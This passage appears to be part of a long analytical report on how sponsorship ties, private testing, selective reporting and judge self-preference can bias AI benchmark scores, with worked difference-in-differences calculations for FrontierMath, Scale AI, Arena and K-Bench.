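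The remaining differences may also favour the sponsor. One maths benchmark may require short numerical answers and another may require proofs. If a developer trains its models to give short answers and funds the benchmark that requires them, comparing the two will show a tie effect even though the sponsored benchmark is sound. Narrower categories would reduce this problem, but if they are too narrow, there will be no untied benchmark left for comparison.

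Another option is to infer the skills from the data. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends Epoch's single scale of ability to four. More scales can absorb more of the legitimate differences between models, but they can also absorb the bias. If one developer had funded most of the benchmarks that define a scale, its models' inflated scores would be mistaken for high ability on that scale, and the estimate of β would be close to zero.

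The untied benchmarks need checking too. In the example, suppose that Model B's developer had secretly funded Benchmark 2 and that B's score there was inflated by 6 points. Without the inflation, B would have scored 46, and A's lead on Benchmark 2 would have been 15 points instead of 12. The estimated tie effect on Benchmark 1 would fall from 4 points to 1, because B's inflated score on Benchmark 2 had produced the other 3.

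### FrontierMath and the problems OpenAI could not see

Evaluators can make a cleaner comparison when testing whether access to questions helps a sponsor, because they can withhold some of the questions. The shared and withheld questions can cover the same skill in the same format, so a sponsor that benefits from access should do relatively better on the shared ones. FrontierMath divides its questions this way.

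OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's core of 300 problems, Tiers 1–3, from Epoch AI and owns them. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement by Epoch, says that Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results but needs written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI later paid for a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. Epoch published 12 of the 350 problems as examples and scores models on the other 338.

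Epoch AI restricts OpenAI's access to the two sets differently, as its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains. OpenAI has all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20 entirely. Only those 20 are a holdout set in the strict sense, because a developer that has a problem without its solution can still pay a mathematician to solve it or train its model on similar problems.

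Epoch has published OpenAI's results on both parts for several models. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count a problem as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems whose solutions Epoch withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
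| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems OpenAI had seen. Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, meaning no sign that training had adapted the model to those particular problems. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, the direction one would expect from bias. Epoch reported that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

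These figures make a large effect of access look unlikely, but they do not rule one out, because the two parts of Tier 4 may not be equally hard. If they were, chance would produce a gap as extreme as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time, so it is more plausible that the 20 withheld problems happen to be easier. If they are much easier, OpenAI's models could have gained from access and still have done worse on the problems that were not withheld. The three models' results also do little to confirm one another, since they all come from the same 48 problems.

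Rival models would reveal the difference in difficulty, because their developers had not seen either part. The effect of access is

(OpenAI's score − rival's score, on seen problems) − (OpenAI's score − rival's score, on withheld problems).

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% and 55% in Tier 4. Suppose a rival had scored 10% and 50%. The effect of access would be

(25 − 10) − (55 − 50) = 10 points.

If the rival had scored 25% and 45% instead, the effect would be

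(25 − 25) − (55 − 45) = −10 points.

OpenAI's scores are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot show whether access helped. Epoch has rivals' results that could, because it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on the same 48 problems as GPT-5 Pro. But it divided only GPT-5 Pro's results into seen and withheld problems, and it does not appear to have published that division for any rival.

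If Epoch did publish it, the comparison would be more robust than a simple ranking. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems when Epoch tested Grok 4, and that Epoch generally had to mark such problems as wrong. Errors like these lower a rival's total and make OpenAI's lead look bigger, but they would not bias the difference-in-differences as long as they were equally common in both parts of the test.

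However, the rivals also have ties to Epoch. xAI paid for that evaluation of Grok 4, and Google commissioned *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, in which Deep Think set records on Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. Epoch says it kept editorial control in both cases. Those payments matter less here than in a comparison of total scores, because if Epoch were generally lenient towards a customer, that would raise the customer's scores on both parts of the benchmark and cancel out in a comparison between them.

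The holdout test measures only the advantage of having seen particular problems. If OpenAI's funding had led Epoch to choose topics or answer formats that suited OpenAI's models, the seen and withheld problems would both have reflected that choice, so its effect would also cancel out when the two sets were compared. An analyst would need other maths benchmarks to look for this kind of bias.

Errors in the benchmark also weaken these results. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems among the 50 in Tier 4. All the results in the table predate that version. If problems with errors were more common in the seen part, they could explain why OpenAI's models did worse there.

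The faults in Epoch's answer key could also help show whether OpenAI's models were trained on it. A model that solves a problem properly will not normally reach the same wrong answer as the key. If OpenAI's models gave those wrong answers more often than rival models did, and only on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, training on the answer key would be the most likely explanation. Epoch could check this from its stored results.

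New models will be less informative than old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. A model that solves nearly every problem must score about equally well on both parts, whether or not its developer's access ever helped.

### How Epoch and OpenAI responded

The public did not learn of OpenAI's role until the company announced its o3 model in December 2024, more than a month after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. Epoch said its contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission. It also admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known the details, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that Epoch "should have pushed harder" for the right to be open about the partnership.

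OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This denial covers more than training, because a developer can also use a benchmark to decide which version of a model to keep. But it applies only to those two models, and the published comparisons of seen and withheld problems involve later models.

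*The Benchmark Trap* argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. This criticism applies whether or not the deal raised OpenAI's score. When OpenAI announced o3, it had run the test itself, and readers had no holdout results to check. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's own tests used 290. The later results give reason to doubt that access helped much, but they cannot show that the original score was sound.

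### Scale AI before and after Meta's investment

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so an analyst can compare scores on Scale's benchmarks from before and after the investment. These benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge that Scale created with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The exam first appeared in early 2025, before the purchase.

Simply asking whether Meta's models rose on Scale's tests after the purchase would be misleading, because they may have improved everywhere. Let L be the average lead of Meta's models over rivals' models of about the same age, with a negative number if Meta's trail. The effect of the purchase is then

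β = [L(Scale's tests, after) − L(other tests, after)] − [L(Scale's tests, before) − L(other tests, before)].

Suppose Meta's models trailed by 10 points on Scale's tests and by 9 on other tests before the purchase. Afterwards they trail by 2 points and 6 points. These figures are invented, but they give

[−2 − (−6)] − [−10 − (−9)] = 4 + 1 = 5 points.

The calculation follows Kedia and colleagues' before-and-after check on Moody's. It removes the effects of any general improvement in Meta's models and any steady advantage or disadvantage they had on Scale's tests. It assumes that without the purchase, Meta's standing on Scale's tests would have changed as much as its standing on other tests.

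That assumption could be wrong. Scale's chief executive moved to Meta as part of the deal, so Meta may have gained people who know how to build models for the kinds of task that Scale tests. That would be a real change in Meta's strengths, caused by the tie and occurring at the same time. Comparing tests of the same skill would remove part of this effect. Meta had also been Scale's customer since 2019, so the two companies already had a tie when the earlier scores were produced, and the calculation would measure only what the investment added.

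Meta's earlier scores may also be unreliable. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" for the Llama 4 models of 2025, with different models used for different benchmarks. If Meta's scores on other tests were too high before the purchase, the later change would look too favourable to Meta. An analyst should therefore use only scores that outsiders obtained on publicly available models.

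Meta also released few important models on either side of the purchase, so there are few independent cases. It would help to repeat the calculation for companies that bought no stake in Scale. If Google's or Anthropic's standing on Scale's tests often moves by 5 points from one year to the next, a 5-point change for Meta would mean little. Private questions could also help to separate possible causes. A gain only on questions that Scale had kept private from other developers would suggest that Scale had shared test items with Meta, while a gain on both public and private questions would fit an improvement in the skills of Meta's models.

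### Questions written by a model's own family

A benchmark can also be tied to a developer when the developer's language model writes the questions. Researchers increasingly use models to propose benchmark questions, and a model might score higher on questions like its own. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) checked for this in a benchmark of 240 questions, each asking whether a given version of a program satisfies a stated requirement, such as "at least 2.0 but below 3".

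A quarter of the questions came from the official test suites of three software systems. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed another quarter in response to the same prompt for difficult questions. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers. They took the correct answer from two independently written programs and kept a question only if the programs agreed. A model therefore could not gain from a biased answer key.

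They then tested six models and compared each one's accuracy on questions from its own family with its accuracy on questions from the other two families. No model had a statistically significant advantage on its own family's questions. The largest advantage was 10 points, for GPT-4.1 (p ≈ 0.10). The only significant difference was for Gemini, which scored about 14 points lower on its own family's questions (p = 0.02). The table averages the results within each family.

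| Family | Own family's questions (%) | Other families' questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (two models) | 87.2 | 84.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT (three models) | 81.5 | 73.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemini (one model) | 70.0 | 83.9 | −13.9 |

The Gemini result, which Chen and Liu describe as the opposite of favouritism, may only mean that Gemini wrote the hardest questions. That would lower Gemini's score on its own questions. It would also lower the Claude and GPT models' scores on "other families' questions", making both families appear to favour themselves. The table shows this pattern.

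The regression separates difficulty from favouritism. If Gemini's questions are x points harder than everyone else's, Gemini's gap falls by x, while the Claude and GPT gaps each rise by x ÷ 2. The three changes add up to zero. The same is true for the difficulty of the other families' questions, so the average of the three gaps is free of it:

β = (2.9 + 7.7 − 13.9) ÷ 3 = −1.1 points.

The estimated advantage is therefore close to zero, which supports Chen and Liu's conclusion and removes most of the reason to think that Gemini is biased against itself. The calculation assumes that a question is harder or easier by the same amount for every model, and that the advantage is the same for each family. With only 60 questions from each family, the true advantage could be several points higher or lower.

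SemVerBench shows that models need not do better on questions from their own family when software decides the correct answer. This is only limited reassurance, because having a model grade open-ended answers is a different matter, and the models' developers had no part in the study. A company that writes a benchmark can choose the subject, discard questions after seeing its own model's results and set the scoring rules, but Chen and Liu's proposers could do none of these things.

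### When a rival leads on a developer's benchmark

Companies sometimes score lower than competitors on benchmarks they funded. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the benchmark's Tier 4, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch ran both models with its standard software and at maximum reasoning effort.

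By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on FrontierScience, a benchmark of olympiad and research-level science problems that OpenAI built itself, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The test may suit OpenAI's models, or GPT-5.2 may simply have been the best model at science when the test came out.

Neither result is strong evidence about β, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models would have been without bias. If Claude Fable 5 would have led GPT-5.5 by 20 points on maths problems that OpenAI had never seen, a lead of 13 points would imply a 7-point bias in OpenAI's favour. A rival's win therefore rules out only a bias large enough to have reversed the order. GPT-5.2's first place on FrontierScience would be evidence of bias only if its lead there was larger than on science tests that OpenAI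 had no part in.

A developer may even have reason to build a test that its own model does badly on. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models score poorly on them. A company that wants a difficult test might write many questions and keep those its own model gets wrong. This would lower that model's score more than its rivals', since rivals make different mistakes. β would be negative at launch, and could turn positive later if the company trained its next model on similar questions. An analyst should therefore estimate the tie effect separately for models released before and after the benchmark.

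## Can private testing and unreported scores be detected?

Published scores can mislead even when the benchmark is fair and the grading is accurate. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or run 30 benchmarks and announce only the ten where the model did well. Drug companies similarly left unfavourable trials unpublished. Analysts have to infer the missing AI scores from the published ones or obtain them from someone else.

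### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The best-documented case is Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources covering 2 million battles (comparisons of two anonymous answers), 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Because Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

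"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. It found another 16 from Meta on Arena's image leaderboard, and none from academic labs. Some of these attributions may be wrong, because a model can misstate its maker. Meta's count may also be unusually high compared with those of developers that had nothing to release, because the three months studied coincided with its Llama 4 launch.

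Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had capacity to test. LMArena also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts could be largely true if private testing was open to everyone but few small developers knew about it. Open access also favours developers that submit the most variants.

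Arena did not show all models equally often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest labs often have several of the best. Model quality is therefore a confounder, and an analyst looking for favouritism would have to compare models of similar rank and age from developers with and without ties to Arena.

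The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models, mainly because they counted different sets of models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are free to download but not fully open-source, for a total of 38.6%.

Removals were more even than sampling. Arena had officially retired 47 of the 243 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 88% of downloadable ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. Removal can distort the ranking because Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π(i) and assumes that

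probability that i beats j = π(i) ÷ [π(i) + π(j)].

The formula lets Arena rank two models that were never compared directly, if both faced common opponents under similar conditions. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking changed because that model's score still reflected the old tasks. Since the win rates were invented, the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how inaccurate Arena's real rankings were.

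A developer whose models appear often also receives more user prompts, which it can use for training. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so the gain was specific to prompts like Arena's.

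The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a "112%" gain. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the figure is weak evidence about scores on Arena itself. The objection is fair regarding the size of the gain, but some benefit on Arena is likely because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

### How much can a developer gain by picking the best of N?

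Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants. Each score equals the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation s. The developer publishes the highest score, which will usually be one with a lucky error. For normally distributed errors, the expected inflation is

inflation = c(N) × s,

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for ten variants and 2 for 27.

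The error s depends on the number of votes. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a battle. If a model faces opponents of similar strength and there are no ties, s is roughly 347 ÷ √n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. This gives the following inflation:

| Variants tested | c(N) | Inflation with 1,000 votes each (points) | Inflation with 3,000 votes each (points) |
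|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's own simulation, which used real battles, produced a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. Voting error alone is too small to produce that much spread, so most of the simulated gain must come from assumed differences between the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena, makes this criticism.

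Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. LMArena is therefore right that this gap is ordinary noise, but the best-of-N strategy exploits such noise. Here, publishing only the higher score instead of only the lower one would rank the model four places higher.

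Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time, so one was probably better. But the 38 points may overstate the difference, because the researchers describe the two scores as the lowest and highest they obtained.

### Separating luck from a better model

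Developers have a legitimate reason to test several variants, since they want to release the best one. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping them find it is part of a benchmark's job. The gain from picking the highest score therefore has two parts, a real improvement and luck. Let v be the standard deviation of the variants' true quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the expected amounts are

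real improvement = c(N) × v² ÷ √(v² + s²)

luck = c(N) × s² ÷ √(v² + s²).

If 27 variants all have a true score of 1,200 and s = 10, the winner will score about 1,220, and all 20 extra points are luck. If their true scores instead vary around an average of 1,200 with v = 20, the winner will score about 1,245, with 36 of the extra points coming from real improvement and 9 from luck. More variation in true quality raises the winning score but reduces the part due to luck.

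A retest on fresh votes tells the two parts apart, because the winner keeps its quality but not its lucky errors. In the first case its score should fall from 1,220 to about 1,200, and in the second from 1,245 to about 1,236. The expected fall equals the inflation. Scores can also drift because voters, prompts and competitors change, so an analyst should subtract the average fall of models whose developers submitted only one version:

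inflation = (first score − fresh score, for winners of private tests) − (first score − fresh score, for single submissions).

A fall in one model's rating is too noisy to mean much, so the test needs an average over many models. Arena could run it directly because it holds every vote. Outsiders could approximate it from old copies of the leaderboard, which give ratings and vote counts by date. If a rating is treated as a simple average of votes, a model rated 1,245 after 3,000 votes and 1,240 after 6,000 must have averaged about 1,235 over the second 3,000, a fall of 10 points. Changes in Arena's scoring method would distort this estimate.

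Arena's continuous voting reduces the inflation by the same arithmetic. Arena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the votes used to pick the winner also counted toward its first published score. If those votes stay in the total, an inflation of 13 points after 3,000 votes will fall to 6.5 after 6,000 and to 1.3 after 30,000. Arena is right that the bias disappears in the long run, but a developer gets most of its publicity on launch day.

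LMArena promised in its reply to mark some scores as provisional. Since 18 September 2025, it has labelled the scores of models tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025, it also began to give less weight to battles involving models that appear often. This offsets the effect of unequal sampling on the ranking, but not on the prompts that developers receive. The changelog also shows that Arena can rescore a model from a chosen date. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

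Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and capping private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Arena promised neither, and its stated policy is to publish results only for publicly available models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, so there could be nearly as many unpublished scores as published ones. If Arena published just the number of variants behind each release, readers could look up c(N) and estimate the inflation themselves.

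### When the tested model is not the released one

A retest on fresh votes would not have exposed the best-known problem with Llama 4, which was that the version Meta entered on LMArena differed from the one the public could download. Meta's entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The standard, downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Fresh votes on the experimental version would probably have confirmed its high score, because users did prefer its answers.

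In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to human preferences. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions.

An evaluator can detect such a substitution by comparing the score of the version on the leaderboard with the score of the version that customers can use. The same evaluator has to score both versions in the same period. For Llama 4, the two versions ranked 30 places apart. The Decoder cautions that the differences between neighbouring models are often marginal, so the gap in points would be a better measure than the gap in ranks.

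### Luck at the top of ordinary benchmarks

Picking the highest score also inflates rankings on benchmarks where nobody tests in private. The leader of a public ranking is the best of all the models on it, and has probably been lucky with the questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified they had 173 models' results on 500 tasks, and used a method called the bootstrap:

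- Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank the models on that sample.
- Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The difference is its luck in that sample.
- Average the difference over 5,000 samples, then multiply by √(268 ÷ 500), because luck matters less on a longer test.

Two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leaders' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73.

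The correction accounts only for the models on the leaderboard. If each developer had tried ten versions and submitted one, the true number of competitors would be far higher than 173 and the estimate of 0.9 would be too low. Revealing all of the luck in the winner's score would also require testing the model on new tasks of the same kind, because a model that happened to suit the original 500 tasks would suit them again in a rerun.

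### Scores left out of a launch

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention when they release a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded these choices by hand for 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

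In launch announcements, developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

Such variety could arise because developers picked whichever benchmarks made each model look best, or because they chose tests to suit each model's purpose, replaced tests that had become too easy or tried out new ones. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs the models' scores on the benchmarks that their launches left out.

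Outside testers can supply those scores. Let H(m,b) equal 1 if the launch of model m highlighted benchmark b, and 0 if it did not. The regression keeps the model and benchmark constants from the test for tied benchmarks and puts H(m,b) in place of the tie:

y(m,b) = α(m) + γ(b) + λ·H(m,b) + ε(m,b).

The coefficient λ measures how many more points models score on highlighted benchmarks than on omitted ones. Every score y(m,b) should come from outsiders, because any exaggeration in developers' own scores would raise λ.

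In this invented example, Model B's launch highlighted both benchmarks and Model A's highlighted only the first:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 (omitted from A's launch) |
| Model B | 74 | 66 |

Model A leads by 6 points on the benchmark it highlighted and trails by 6 on the one it left out, so

λ = (80 − 74) − (60 − 66) = 12 points.

A positive λ does not prove selective reporting, which means withholding results because they are unfavourable. If Model A is a coding model and Benchmark 2 tests vision, the score might be missing because the developer never ran the test. Comparing benchmarks that test the same skill can reduce this problem.

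A stricter version includes only benchmarks that the developer highlighted for its previous model and then dropped, much as drug companies replaced the main outcome they had announced. The developer knew about these benchmarks and once thought them relevant. If it dropped them mainly when the new model had fallen behind its rivals, selective reporting is a likely explanation. If rivals dropped the same benchmark at the same time, it had probably become too easy.

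Benchmarking-Cultures-25 supplies H(m,b), but outsiders seldom run a benchmark that only one launch has mentioned, so the test would have to rely on widely used benchmarks. Outsiders also choose what to run, so some omitted scores would stay missing. The dataset covers announcements, not the longer technical documents that often accompany them. A low score that appears only in a technical document is played down but not withheld. CAISI has already compared the developer's chosen benchmarks with others for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

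### Tests for missing studies

Medical statisticians have developed several tests that use only published results to detect missing ones. Turner and colleagues doubted that any of them works reliably, and AI benchmarks rarely provide the data these tests need.

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with the size of the effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Large studies cluster near the true effect, and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form a funnel. If researchers withhold small studies with poor results, one side of the funnel will be missing. Egger's test measures this lopsidedness by fitting the line

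effect(i) = b + a × standard error(i),

with more weight on the precise studies. Without missing results or other differences between large and small studies, a should be about zero. For AI, the effect could be a new model's reported lead over its main rival. Suppose the leads average 3 points on benchmarks where the standard error is 1 point, 5 points where it is 3, and 9 points where it is 7. The line then has a = 1 and b = 2, which suggests a true lead of about 2 points and missing poor results on the short tests.

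The test needs perhaps ten or more estimates of roughly the same effect, with standard errors that vary widely. Benchmarks vary in length, and an analyst can calculate part of the standard error from the number of questions, but the other parts are usually unknown. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to code 40 technical reports on downloadable models, and found that only four reported more than one training run and only eight reran the rival models under the same set-up. Short benchmarks also differ from long ones in content, which is a more serious problem. Many short ones are hard mathematics contests, on which a new model may have a larger real lead. That would make the funnel lopsided even if nobody had withheld a score.

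The excess-significance test compares the number of statistically significant results with the expected number. To calculate the expected number, the analyst estimates each study's power, which is its probability of reaching significance given a plausible true effect, and adds up the estimates. If ten studies each have a power of 50%, about five should be significant. Nine or more would be significant only about 1% of the time, so nine would suggest that some nonsignificant results are missing or that someone has adjusted the analyses.

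AI announcements rarely report statistical significance, but an analyst could use claims to rank first instead. The analyst would use outsiders' scores to estimate the probability that each new model came first on each benchmark in its developer's own test, then compare the sum of these probabilities with the number of first places announced. This requires good estimates of the true leads and of the errors in the scores. It also requires a fixed list of rivals, because a developer can claim first place by leaving the best competitor out of the comparison.

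A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-curve uses only the significant results. More of their p-values lie near 0.01 than near 0.05 when an effect is real, and they are spread evenly when there is no effect. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

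Of these tools, the p-curve transfers worst to AI benchmarks. An analyst could calculate approximate p-values from scores and question counts, but the method relies on results being published because their p-values fall below 0.05. AI developers have no such rule and may announce a half-point lead whether its p-value is 0.04 or 0.4.

Selection models directly estimate how the probability of publication depends on the result. The analyst assumes a distribution for all results, published or not, and a form for this dependence, then finds the parameter values that best fit the published data. In medicine, the analyst usually has to infer the unpublished results from the assumed distribution, so the estimate will be wrong if that distribution is wrong.

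AI has an advantage here, because outsiders can later measure what a developer left out. Suppose their scores show that new models lead their main rivals on 40% of benchmarks and trail on 60%, while 80% of the scores in launch announcements are leads. The chance of announcing a trailing score, relative to a leading one, is

(20 ÷ 60) ÷ (80 ÷ 40) = 1/6.

Developers would then be six times as likely to announce a lead as a deficit. The figure has the same weakness as λ, since developers may announce the tests that suit a model's purpose. It is also reliable only if outsiders ran a fair sample of the omitted benchmarks.

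### Bunching just above the previous best

The threshold that matters most in AI announcements is probably the previous best score, since passing it lets a developer claim the lead. If developers rerun tests or adjust settings until they pass it, too many scores will lie just above the threshold and too few just below. For each new model, let

x = reported score − best earlier score on that benchmark.

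The analyst chooses a narrow window, such as one point on either side of zero, and counts the values of x in each half. Without manipulation or missing scores, the distribution should be smooth around zero and the two counts should be about equal. A split at least as uneven as 24 scores just above zero and eight just below would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues' results show why the window should be narrow. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This makes many of the records doubtful, but it is not evidence of bunching, because every record is above the previous one by definition and small steps are normal when many developers compete closely. The test also requires data on scores that narrowly missed the record.

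An excess of models above the threshold could be honest, because a team may keep improving its model until it takes the lead and then release it. Rerunning models from both sides of the threshold on new questions would be the equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. Models that passed the threshold through real improvement should mostly keep their lead, while those that passed through lucky runs should fall back.

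A shortage of scores just below the threshold may mean only that developers left results that fell just short out of their announcements. This selective reporting is the more likely explanation if scores measured by outsiders fill the gap. If they don't, the timing of releases is a more likely explanation.

On a contest with 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so a one-point window around the best earlier score would contain only ties. The analyst should count questions instead. The best earlier score must be the one known on launch day, and developers may disagree about which earlier scores count. To use the test for sponsorship bias, the analyst would compare bunching on benchmarks linked to the developer with bunching on unlinked benchmarks of similar length and popularity. A developer can rerun a benchmark it controls, or change its settings, more easily than an outsider can,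 so any manipulation should be more visible on those benchmarks.

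## Do AI judges and safety raters favour companies they are tied to?

Graders' favouritism can also bias a score. Software can mark a multiple-choice test, but a person or an AI model has to judge an essay, a research report or a company's safety plan. AI judges are the easiest graders to study because they can grade thousands of answers, including their own, at little cost. Human safety raters are harder to study because each grades only a handful of companies once or twice a year, but the same calculations apply to them.

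### Judges that grade one another

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. To detect it, researchers have several models grade their own and one another's answers, then arrange the scores in a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each model. The grid helps researchers tell whether a judge gives itself a high score because it is lenient with everyone, because its work is good, or because it favours itself.

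In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built such a grid from 178 user requests to their company's scientific research agent. Nine models attempted every request. Three AI judges then opened the files each model had produced and graded all 1,602 attempts from 0 to 10, without seeing the models' names. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models, but the third, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, was not.

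The formula for the self-preference of judge j is

SP(j) = (j's score for itself − j's average score for the other models) − (peers' score for j − peers' average score for the other models),

where the peers are the other two judges. Comparing j's score for itself with its scores for others removes its general strictness. Subtracting the same gap as the peers see it removes j's real quality, provided that the peers judge it correctly. This is another difference-in-differences.

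| | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Grok 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its score for itself | 7.90 | 7.26 |
| Its average for the other models | 5.06 | 6.11 |
| Peers' score for it | 8.10 | 6.80 |
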